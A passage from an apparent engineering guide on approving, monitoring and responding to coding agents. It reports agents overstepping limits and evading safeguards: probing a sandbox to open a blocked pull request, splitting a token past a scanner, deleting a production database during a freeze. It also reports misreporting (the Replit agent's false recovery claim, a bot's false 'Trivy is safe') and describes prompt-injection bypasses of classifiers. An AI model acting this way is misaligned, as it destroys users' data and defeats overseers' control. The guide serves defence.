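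Part of the problem was that the classifier never checked 93 of the changes (36.8%), because they were edits to files in the project folder. For instance, when the agent couldn't find the command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list of stored files instead. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised changes it did check, and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be hard. One kind of task, deleting stored files, also produced 78 of the 115 misses. But the gap in coverage matters to infrastructure teams, whose project folders contain Terraform files and pipeline definitions. Auto mode leaves edits to those files to change review, so a job that applies the edits before anyone reviews them would remove the only check.

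*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a different weakness, that the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. For example, `make clean` runs instructions from a file in the project, and these may delete temporary files or the source code. On 682 tasks with various dangers, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and in 19.7% when no approval was required. When the researchers hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. Auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model in these tests, so the results are better evidence about the method than about Anthropic's product.

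Wu and colleagues propose a system that, like Tether, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace. Unlike Tether, it has a model judge the effects, such as changed files and attempted connections. Used inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, it cut the harm rate from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. A model that only predicted a command's effects prevented about as much harm, but blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked the same as harmful ones, compared with 1.0% for a model given the real effects.

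A trial run in an isolated copy can't show an approver what an action will do to an outside system. The PocketOS agent's request to Railway, for example, would have failed in a copy with no network access. The approver would have seen an attempted connection, but not that the request would delete the production database.

The sharpest disagreement is over prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against those models, so the classifier had almost no room to improve the result. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about such checks, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

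The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of the zero result. Within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got past auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). His attacks worked in three or four of every five attempts. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* points out that both results can be true, because Rehberger's method wasn't among the 72 attacks. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a new one will fail.

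In March, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that any model-based protection is unpredictable. He would rather have a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that their classifiers guarantee nothing. But a sandbox can't tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one inside the area where the agent may work, so a team that can run both should use both.

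### Dividing up the decisions

On this evidence, having a person approve every risky command is the weakest of the three arrangements for long sessions. A classifier should handle most commands, but it isn't good enough to be the last check on a production system. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. For the billing service, the division might look like this:

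| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Reading code, editing files on a working branch | Nobody beforehand; change review covers the result |
| Running tests, installing listed packages, using the staging service | The classifier |
| Changing production, granting access, writing to customers | A named person |
| Deleting backups, sending secrets outside the company | Nobody; a policy refuses |

Claude Code supports this division. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the tool applies a team's "deny" and "ask" rules before the classifier evaluates an action, so the classifier can't approve anything the team has reserved for a person.

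Reducing the number of prompts won't make people good at answering them, as the 17% for fresh testers shows. The prompts also have to be easier to judge. A prompt for a production change could include the system's name, what would change, and whether anyone can undo it. "Delete volume 7f3a (production database, 40 GB, no separate backup)" is far harder to approve by reflex than a line of code containing an identifier. The details should come from the hosting service, because an agent that is wrong about the volume would also describe it wrongly.

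Teams can also shorten the list of irreversible actions, since a delay like Railway's gives them time to reverse a mistaken approval.

### What an approval proves

The sixth assumption of older automation was that an approval meant someone had looked. In Anthropic's test, 910 of 1,053 people approved a clearly dangerous command. Some of them must have read the prompt without understanding it, but an approval log would not distinguish them from those who never read it.

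Often no person is involved in an approval. An action may run because of a rule somebody wrote months ago, because a classifier allowed it, or because the user had switched the checks off. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as permission. An auditor who finds "approved" beside an action needs to know which of these happened, so the log should record who or what approved it, the exact text of the prompt, and how long the person took to answer. The response time matters because an approval given within a second of a long command appearing is weak evidence that the person reviewed it.

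A team can use Anthropic's method to test how well its reviewers catch dangerous commands. The team tells staff that tests will take place, then occasionally replaces the text of an approval prompt with a dangerous command that never runs. If reviewers approve most of these commands, the team should stop counting their approval as a safeguard against real ones.

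## Monitoring and drift

Some dangerous actions will get past any approval process, and a team can find them afterwards only if it keeps good records that it can search.

### What to record

A record is good enough if someone who wasn't there can work out what the agent did, on whose authority, and what changed as a result.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The request and any later instructions | Did the user ask for this? |
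| The model name the team requested, the name the provider reported, and the settings | Did the model change between two runs? |
| Versions of instruction files, memory, tools and policy | Which rules was the agent working under? |
| Each tool call with its full arguments and result | Which volume did the agent delete? |
| The identity and credential behind each call | Did the token belong to this task? |
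| Refusals, errors and retries | Did the agent try to get round a block? |
| Approvals, with the prompt's text and who or what answered | Did a person see this action? |
| Outbound connections | Did data leave, and where did it go? |
| Changes to files, cloud resources and permissions | What needs repair? |

An ordinary build log records little of what an agent does, because it mostly captures what commands print. That is usually enough for a script, whose commands are in the repository. An agent chooses its commands during the job, so the repository doesn't list them, and a command that succeeds without printing anything may leave no trace in the log. If a billing service's repair agent failed twice, disabled the failing test and then passed, the log of the last build would still end with the usual "all tests passed" line.

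Even a log designed for agents can omit too much. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, whether the important actions appear in the log at all, from fidelity, whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. A log that records an agent's database call but omits the query and the returned data covers the call with poor fidelity. In the PocketOS case, an entry such as "request to Railway: success" would have covered the deletion, but an investigator would also have needed the arguments to see which volume the agent deleted, and the credential to see that the agent's token was meant for managing web domains.

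A team needs both model names because a provider can change the model behind a name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents an agent-testing tool that stores both names for every run. The tool also saves the complete text sent to the model before each step, so nobody has to guess from the agent's behaviour what it had read. Retries make a record tedious to read, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that hiding them in a viewer may remove the evidence under dispute.

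An agent that can write to its own log could also change it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the log, in both directions, with an independent record that every relevant action has to reach, such as the cloud provider's log for cloud actions. A deletion that appears only in the provider's log suggests that the agent called the cloud directly from a shell. If a deletion appears only in the agent's log, either the deletion failed or the log is wrong. The comparison can't reveal an action that neither log recorded. On a runner, an independent record can come from the operating system, where the tool described in *AgentSight* (2025) observes network traffic and system calls.

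Such detailed records are a security risk, because tool results can contain passwords and customers' data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive inputs, limiting who may read the logs and for what purpose, and setting how long to keep them. Deleting logs early reduces the risk of a leak but may remove evidence. Anthropic found its January incident about seven months later, and could not have done so if it had deleted its transcripts after 90 days.

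### How many alerts are real

A complete record of an agent's actions is far too long for anyone to read, so a program has to pick out the ones that deserve attention. The usefulness of its alerts depends heavily on how rare dangerous actions are.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month, of which 100 are dangerous (an invented base rate), and its monitor has the error rates Anthropic reported for its classifier in March, missing 17% of dangerous actions and flagging 0.4% of harmless ones. The monitor would raise 83 true alerts and about 4,000 false ones, so only about 2% of the alerts would be real. An engineer who spent five minutes on each alert would need about 340 hours to find the 83 real ones.

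An alert from this monitor still raises the chance that an action is dangerous from one in 10,000 to about one in 50. That justifies reviewing the action, but not an automatic response that would do damage if the alert were false.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on 52 cases, but this hardly affects the share of alerts that are real. If the true miss rate were 9% or 30%, the company would get 91 or 70 true alerts, and that share would still be about 2%. The base rate matters much more. If 1,000 of the million actions were dangerous, about 17% of alerts would be real, and if only ten were, about 0.2% would be. A team can estimate its own base rate by having someone carefully examine a random sample of sessions, though it would need a large sample to find anything so rare.

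The same error rates cause much less trouble when a program blocks the action instead of alerting a person. Anthropic points out that after a false positive, the agent only has to retry once, and it usually finds another way to do the work. A person who has to read 49 false alerts for every real one will probably start dismissing them by reflex, as people do with approval prompts.

One remedy is to alert someone only when two independent signs appear together. For example, a connection to an unfamiliar address might accompany half of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Another remedy is to alert someone only about irreversible actions, which might make up 10,000 of the million actions and include 60 of the 100 dangerous ones. These numbers are also invented.

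| When the monitor alerts a person | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Dangerous actions with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the classifier flags an action | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | 17 |
| When the classifier flags it and there is an unfamiliar connection | 42 | 40 | 51% | 58 |
| When the classifier flags it and it is irreversible | 50 | 40 | 56% | 50 |

Both remedies make the alerts worth reading but miss at least half of the dangerous actions. This is easier to accept for reversible actions, because the team can repair the damage if it finds out later.

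How much combining signs helps depends on whether they are independent. For example, a classifier might wrongly flag many harmless uploads, which also produce unfamiliar connections. If 20% of the classifier's false alarms came with such a connection instead of 1%, there would be 800 false alerts, and only about 5% of all alerts would be real. A classifier may also raise more false alarms on deletions than on other actions. If the false-alarm rate for irreversible actions were 4%, about 11% of alerts on those actions would be real. A team should measure these rates on its own records before relying on either remedy.

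### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI has monitored its own staff's coding agents on a much larger scale. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reads each session, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end. The system assigns anything suspicious a category and a severity, then passes it to people for review.

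In five months, the system covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

At most about one run in 10,000 therefore produced a moderate alert, few enough for people to investigate. But the alert count doesn't show how many runs were dangerous, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in ordinary use. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees separately reported. This is only modestly reassuring, because employees report what they notice, and those cases are probably the easiest to detect. The monitor also performed perfectly in separate tests where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers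 those tests easier in several respects than real use.

One case in Tarre's account shows why a monitor should read whole sessions. An agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It built a payload piece by piece, so that each step would seem harmless on its own, and eventually switched to a method that complied with the rules. OpenAI found that its own standing instructions had encouraged this behaviour. Rewording them made similar incidents less frequent but didn't stop them.

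A review that starts after a session ends can't prevent damage during that session. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that was designed to work unattended for very long periods and for which such reviews were not enough. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a barrier.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub, which the sandbox was supposed to block. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and opened the pull request. OpenAI soon closed it, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

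In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions, but a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. It said in both its reasoning and its messages to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A monitor that judged each action separately might have found nothing wrong with either piece.

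After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a running session. The user then examines the session and can resume it if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. OpenAI gives no counts or false-alarm rate. The replays may also overstate the safeguards' effectiveness, since similar incidents had shaped their design. The actions OpenAI rated as low severity include some alarming behaviour, such as an agent connecting to other machines without a good reason. In another case,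 the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The report covers staff's use of this model, not the hacking tests from which agents broke into Hugging Face the same month. OpenAI had changed both the model and the monitoring, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, the pause let OpenAI test a fix before agents had another chance to do harm.

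Both of OpenAI's monitors read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log this reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that the written reasoning of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had become a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Anthropic regards checks on actions and on reasoning as complementary. Checking actions can stop a model that hides its reasons, while checking reasoning can reveal a harmful plan whose steps look harmless. If reasoning becomes less informative, a team will have to rely more on its record of the agent's actions.

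### What counts as drift

Monitoring sessions one at a time can miss a gradual change. An agent that used to skip a failing check once in 500 sessions and now does so once in 50 may still look normal on most days.

Drift is a lasting change in how an agent behaves on comparable tasks, measured against a recorded baseline. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean that an agent exceeds its authorisation during a single run. That is overreach, which counts as drift here only if it becomes more or less common over time.

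If the policy engine refused something in 10% of the repair agent's sessions last month and in 20% this month, the agent may not have changed. If the team has started moving the billing service to a new database, the agent is getting harder tasks that need permissions nobody has granted yet. To check, the team can give the agent last month's tasks again. If refusals return to 10%, the increase came from the new work rather than a change in the agent.

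A single error can look like drift, particularly if it does a lot of damage. The team can run the same task repeatedly to see whether the error has become more common. An attack can also look like drift, but it usually depends on particular text, such as an issue or an instruction file, and the behaviour should stop when the team removes that text. Drift is the likely explanation if the agent still handles old tasks differently from before, over many runs, with no hostile text present.

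An attack can also cause drift. If an attacker gets a malicious instruction file merged, the agent's behaviour changes on every later task. The versions in the audit record would show when the file changed.

### Why agents drift

A new model version is the most obvious cause of drift, but a team may not know that the model has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that providers update models without renaming them. He cites a study in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

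Deliberately switching models can also have a large effect. Cao and colleagues gave 13 models tasks in which an unauthorised shortcut was tempting but unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 57% of runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 17%, though Claude completed 92% of the tasks and Llama only 63%. Every task included this temptation, so the rates are much higher than a team should expect in ordinary work. In general, the more capable models overreached more, but in OpenAI's results, Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor, Sol. A team therefore can't tell from a model's capability whether an upgrade will increase or reduce overreach.

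Edited instructions or memory can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same, as OpenAI's reworded instructions did. A new tool can also change it. For example, if someone gives the repair agent direct access to a database, it may start correcting the data directly instead of fixing the code that produced it.

Accumulated permissions are a less visible cause of drift. As users add rules that let commands run without approval, actions that used to fail start to succeed, and refusals and prompts become rarer. On a chart, this looks like an improvement in the agent's behavior, so a fall in refusals deserves as much attention as a rise.

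Behaviour can also change within a long session. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's program replaces the older part with a summary. This is called compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens to rules during this step. An agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, worked for a while, and then got a request that would break the rule.

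None of the seven models broke a rule while the full text was available. After one summary, they did so in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a closer look at five of the models, they never broke a rule when the summary had kept it, but did so 38% of the time when it had not. The summaries mainly increased violations of a company's own rules, such as a spending limit. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for these rules, compared with six for things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

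The model that writes the summary mattered more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when DeepSeek had written them. A vendor that switched to a cheaper model for summaries could cause drift in an agent whose own model hadn't changed, so a team should record both models. Chen used very short summaries, which lose more rules than longer ones. Reinserting the rule after every summary brought violations back to zero and added about 47 tokens (fragments of words). Rules in the system message, the standing instructions that many agent programs never summarise, also survived.

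Pressure from the code can also build up during a session. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson et al., 2026) tested three models on 12 consecutive coding tasks, with a rule in AGENTS.md and code comments opposing it. In one experiment, the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but by the ninth task was breaking it in all ten runs, while Haiku 4.5 hardly ever broke it. The models gave up rules that conflicted with security or privacy more easily than rules that protected them. An attacker who can edit comments could exploit this by inventing a security concern to make an agent ignore a legitimate instruction. The experiments used small codebases and somewhat artificial choices, so they are better evidence that drift can happen than of how often it does.

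Longer sessions aren't always worse, however. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex and found that a model's style of answering often changed early and then stayed changed. Summaries didn't reliably reverse or strengthen the effect. The study measured style, such as whether the model would name a favourite programming language, so its results don't contradict Chen's. But they suggest that an agent in a fresh session is a poor baseline for one in the middle of its work.

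A change within one session disappears when the session ends. It becomes drift if it recurs, for instance because the team now runs its agents overnight instead of for an hour.

### Detecting drift

A team can count warning signs in ordinary sessions or give the agent the same tests at regular intervals. Counting takes little effort, but a change in workload can affect the count. Fixed tests avoid that problem but need many runs to reveal a rare fault.

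For example, suppose that 10% of the repair agent's sessions normally contain a refusal. In 200 sessions, the team would expect about 20, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2. Three standard deviations above 20 is 32.7, so 33 or more sessions with a refusal would be a strong sign that something had changed. If nothing had changed, a count that high would occur about 0.3% of the time.

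This threshold reliably detects only large changes. If the true rate doubled to 20%, the team would have about a 91% chance of seeing 33 or more such sessions, but only about a 30% chance if the rate rose to 15%. More sessions would make smaller changes easier to detect. A lower threshold would too, but it would also cause more false alarms. Even with a 0.3% chance of a false alarm per check, a team that checks 20 different signs every week should expect about three false alarms a year.

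The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent, which is often untrue in a pipeline. One broken service can cause refusals in dozens of sessions on the same afternoon. Suppose the 200 sessions were 40 tasks that each ran five times with the same result. The standard deviation would then be about 9.5, and 33 sessions with refusals would be ordinary. A team can reduce this problem by counting each task once.

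Suppose a new model version has a fault that occurs in 1% of runs, such as skipping a security scan. If the team runs its 50 fixed tests, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, so the tests will probably miss it. A 95% chance would take about 300 runs. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that every test gives the fault a chance to appear. If the agent skips the scan only when the scanner is slow, runs with a fast scanner will never reveal the fault. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) recommends long simulated runs before deployment, because most of the models it tested did very well on short tests but many drifted from their goals under pressure from accumulated text.

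Kaplan's study adds some useful precautions. He trained two small open models on bad medical or financial advice, then used chat questions to measure how they had changed. Before comparing two versions, he asked each version every question twice. Any difference between a version's two sets of answers had to be chance, so these differences showed how large a gap between versions had to be to mean anything. Most of the variation came from the models being tested rather than the model that scored their answers, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better scorer would have.

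With 30 questions, each in six wordings, Kaplan could detect a change of about three percentage points in a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. For less consistent models, the smallest detectable change was between about 6.5 and 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. In a preliminary run that covered seven kinds of behaviour, two clearly changed but the overall score didn't. A team should therefore track refusals, credential searches and skipped checks separately rather than combine them into one safety score.

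In his most surprising result, a model trained on advice that was 75% harmful answered questions about its own power and resources almost exactly as well as a version trained only on correct advice, when reasoning before answering was switched on. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. His models answered questions in a chat and didn't act as agents, so the size of the effect may not carry over to pipelines. But a team that shortens an agent's reasoning to save money should treat the changed agent as a new version and repeat its tests.

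Statistics on tool use can supplement both methods. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index that includes how often an agent uses each tool, in what order, and with what arguments. These figures also change when the workload changes or someone adds a tool, so a team can use them to decide when to investigate, but not to determine the cause.

### Does the same input give the same behaviour?

This seventh assumption wasn't strictly true of scripts either. A script that installs the newest version of a package can behave differently from day to day, so engineers pin the version. An agent's owner can pin some things too, such as the instruction files and, if the provider allows it, the model version. But a model's output is normally partly random, so pinning versions doesn't make its behaviour repeatable.

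Small variations add up over a run. Kaplan cites a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2023 in which the same version gave a different answer to a repeated question 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. If an agent had an independent 3% chance of choosing differently at each step, two 20-step runs would match completely only about 54% of the time. When OpenAI replayed its model's earlier failures, the model didn't always attempt the same misaligned action again.

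How often an agent does something can still be fairly stable. In Cao and colleagues' repeated runs, the overall rate of overreach had a standard deviation below two percentage points for each of the 13 models. A team can therefore plan around rates, as long as it measures them again whenever the model, instructions, tools, permissions or typical session length change.

Trying to reproduce an incident proves little. If an agent deletes a database and then behaves correctly when someone repeats the request, the fault may just be rare. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, calls rerunning an agent a new experiment, not a reproduction. Only the record of the original run can show what happened, and estimating how likely it is to recur may take hundreds more runs.

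## Responding to a warning sign

When a warning sign appears, a team can note it for later, pause the agent or revoke its access. The team should decide beforehand which response to use for each sign, because the person on call may have only minutes to choose.

### Three grades of response

How alarming a behaviour looks is a poor guide to how serious it is. In February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw opened an issue that told a triage agent at Datadog, a maker of monitoring software, to label every open issue and write a fun story about the bot. The request was bizarre, but the labels would have been easy to remove. An agent opening a settings file looks far more ordinary, but if the file contains a publishing token, anyone who obtains that token could send malicious software to every customer.

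The grade should depend on whether the team can undo the action, and on the agent's blast radius. For the billing service's repair agent, the grades might look like this:

| Response | When it fits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Note it and review it later | The team can easily undo the action, and the agent can reach little beyond its task | Editing an unrelated file on its own branch; reporting a refusal and stopping |
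| Pause the agent | Its next step could be hard to undo | Searching for tokens; trying a refused action by another route |
| Revoke its access immediately | A credential or data may already have leaked, or the agent has changed something outside its task that customers rely on | Reading another job's token; posting encoded text in public; publishing a package |

When an agent searches for tokens in a container that holds no secrets and can reach none, the team only needs to record the search. If the search finds a live token, the team should revoke the token.

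Short-lived credentials make revocation much less disruptive. If the repair agent's token works for one repair, revoking it by mistake stops only that repair, so the team can act on fairly weak evidence. People will hesitate to revoke a token that many jobs share.

### The steps in order

Once a team decides that an incident is serious, it should work through these steps:

1. Stop the run and any agents, background programs or scheduled jobs it started. Freezing the runner and cutting its network connection is better than deleting it, because deletion destroys evidence.
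2. Revoke every credential the agent could read, even if the log shows no use of it. Include any credentials it created.
3. Copy the logs, the conversation and the frozen runner to a place the agent can't write to.
4. Find every change the agent made and every message it sent, including comments that other agents might read.
5. Restore what it damaged, after checking that the backup or older version predates the incident.
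6. Identify the cause, for instance by repeating the task without the outsider's text or with the missing fact supplied.
7. Readmit the agent only after it passes the task it failed.

Revocation comes before the investigation because ending an agent's process changes nothing on other machines. A cloud service still accepts a valid token after the job that received it has ended. A scheduler still starts its next job on time, a package registry keeps serving a published package, and other agents keep acting on what they have already read.

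### Cline's missing token

An unsafe agent's blast radius can include tokens that were never on its own runner, as Cline, a maker of coding agents, found after removing its triage agent. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that from 21 December 2025 anyone could steer this agent by opening an issue, and that it could run shell commands. It had permission only to read the code and write to issues, but it shared a cache (a store of files that later jobs reuse) with the nightly release job, which held Cline's publishing tokens. An attacker could have replaced the cached files and waited for the release job to run them with access to those tokens.

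The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline did nothing until he published it on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the agent and began replacing its credentials. However, somebody deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool. The team checked npm's management page and saw no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one.

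On 17 February, eight days after the agent had gone, an outsider used the token to publish a new version of the tool that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on users' machines without their consent. Luckily, the outsider added nothing malicious. Cline took about eight hours to replace the release and revoke the token.

Cline now tests the old credential after revoking it, a check that would have caught the mistake. Its npm releases no longer use a long-lived token. Cline's audit is a good model for the fourth step. The team examined every release from the eight weeks of exposure and compared the npm packages with the source code file by file.

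### HackerBot-Claw and Trivy

Incomplete revocation did much more damage in the case of Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that Aqua Security maintains and many companies run inside their pipelines.

Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the account of that name attacked seven projects between 21 February and 2 March and ran its own code in at least four of them. On its profile, the account described itself as an autonomous agent powered by Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the workflows it attacked were ordinary scripts, so the campaign is weak evidence about agents that overreach. But the response to a stolen credential is the same whether an agent or a person stole it.

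Trivy had a workflow that ran outsiders' code with the project's own permissions, and the attacker used it to steal an access token. On 28 February the bot used the token to post a message on the project's front page saying that it had revoked the token and that Trivy was safe. Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* relays a maintainer's timeline, compiled from GitHub's audit logs, that dates the first unauthorised use of the token to 27 February. That is about 15 hours before the workflow run in which, by Sharma's account, the token was stolen. About 20 hours after the message, somebody used a compromised token to delete years of Trivy releases.

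Aqua Security disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it didn't revoke them all at once. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the replacement took a few days, and the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new secrets. Suppose token A can read the store where a team keeps token B. If the team replaces B first, anyone holding A can copy the new B and keep using it after the team revokes A. The team has to revoke both before it issues either replacement. Jobs will fail in the meantime, which is presumably why people prefer to replace credentials one by one.

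On 19 March an attacker used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines, so pipelines using those labels fetched code that stole their secrets. The scan then ran normally and produced the output users expected.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates containment to 20:38 UTC that evening, but GitHub's advisory shows that the pipeline component remained exposed until about 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attacker used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions through Docker Hub, a registry for container images. Aqua Security concluded that the attacker had regained access after the first containment effort.

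Aqua couldn't repair all of the damage by changing its own accounts. On developers' machines, the malicious version installed a background service that regularly checked an outside address for more code to run. According to GitHub's advisory, copies of the malicious version may also remain in caches. In February the attacker had published a tampered Trivy extension for a code editor, which launched five AI agents on users' machines with relaxed permission checks and instructions to collect credentials. Aqua also couldn't reuse the deleted version labels when it restored the project, so it published slightly different ones, and users had to edit their own workflows.

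The European Commission was among the victims. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that an attacker took one of the Commission's cloud keys on 19 March and that the first alerts came on 24 March. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) describes the link to Trivy as a strong inference from the date, the kind of credential stolen and the Commission's use of a compromised version. OODA Loop's *European Commission Confirms Data Breach Linked to Trivy Supply Chain Attack* reports that the key let the attackers create new credentials and that they took more than 300 GB of data. Revoking only the stolen key could have left the new credentials working.

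Victims often leave stolen credentials active. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, studied a 2025 attack through Nx, a developer tool, in which malware collected 2,349 credentials. More than 1,100 stayed valid, and attackers later used stolen credentials to make 10,767 private repositories public, exposing another 82,901 secrets. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* found that 64% of the leaked secrets that were valid in 2022 had not been revoked four years later.

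### Datadog's response

Hackerbot-claw also got into a Datadog pipeline but did little there. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, give the times for 27 February:

- At 05:26:25 UTC the bot opened a pull request with a shell command hidden in a file name. The workflow ran the command 17 seconds later, and it failed.
- At 05:26:58 Datadog's AI review system raised an alert.
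- At 05:44:30 the bot opened a second pull request. This time the command worked, and two minutes later the bot had pushed a harmless commit to a new branch.
- At 16:28 Datadog merged a fix.

The alert was about as fast as anyone could hope for, but it came after the first command had run, and the workflow was still enabled when the second attempt came. Disabling the workflow automatically at the first alert would probably have prevented the intrusion.

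The damage was limited by permissions set long before the attack. The workflow's token could write to the repository, but company-wide rules prevented it from changing the main branch or version labels and from approving pull requests. The workflow also had no access to critical secrets. Datadog's responders established this by asking which secrets the workflow could access, what its token allowed, and whether an attacker could overwrite code or released files. A team can answer the same questions for each of its agents before an incident and use the answers to choose a grade.

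Hamsen and colleagues checked their answers against GitHub's audit logs. GitHub has since removed the bot's account, but they found that its activity log was still available, along with an archived copy. In Trivy's case, the attacker deleted the old releases, so nobody can now verify them independently. Evidence on an outside platform can disappear at any time, so responders should copy it on the first day.

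### The Replit deletion and what a confession is worth

In July 2025, an agent on Replit's AI coding platform deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was testing the agent. Fortune reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent wrote that the deletion was "a catastrophic failure on my part", and that it had run commands without permission and "panicked" when its queries came back empty.

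The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he recovered the data anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would separate development and production databases, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The agent's account was therefore right about the deletion but wrong about recovery, and nobody can check whether it "panicked". A model answers "why did you do that?" as it answers any other question, by generating text that fits the conversation. It can reread the commands and any reasoning still in its context, but it has no other record of why it chose them. An apology fits an angry user's question whether or not the details are right.

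Such an account can still save time by showing investigators where to look. If an agent admits to deleting a volume, they can check the hosting company's log for the deletion within minutes. Statements about recovery need checking before anyone acts on them, because a person who wrongly believes the data are gone may start rebuilding and overwrite something recoverable. An agent's claim to have repaired the damage also needs checking. For example, Hackerbot-claw's message that Trivy was safe would not have justified leaving any token active.

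### Automatic stops

The 18 minutes between attempts in Datadog's case are a reason to let a program stop an agent without waiting for a person, as Claude Code already does after repeated refusals. But the hypothetical company in the monitoring example would get about 4,000 false alerts a month, so stopping the agent each time would interrupt harmless work more than 130 times a day.

Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on the chance *p* that the alert is real, the damage *D* that stopping would prevent, and the cost *H* of halting a harmless session. Stopping is the better choice on average when

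*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

In the example, about 2% of alerts were real, so stopping is worthwhile only if it would prevent damage more than 49 times the loss from a false stop. If a false stop wastes 15 minutes, the threshold is about 12 hours of damage. Losing a production database easily exceeds that, but an unwanted edit on a branch doesn't. In practice these quantities are guesses, and the formula assumes that a stop prevents all the damage, but it still shows why the grades depend on reversibility and blast radius.

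Stopping an agent can also cause harm. Suppose a deployment agent has renamed a column in the production database and is about to install the code that uses the new name. If a monitor stops the agent at that moment, the old code will still query the old column name, which no longer exists, and no customer will be able to open an invoice. If two hours are lost to the outage, the threshold in the formula rises to 98 hours.

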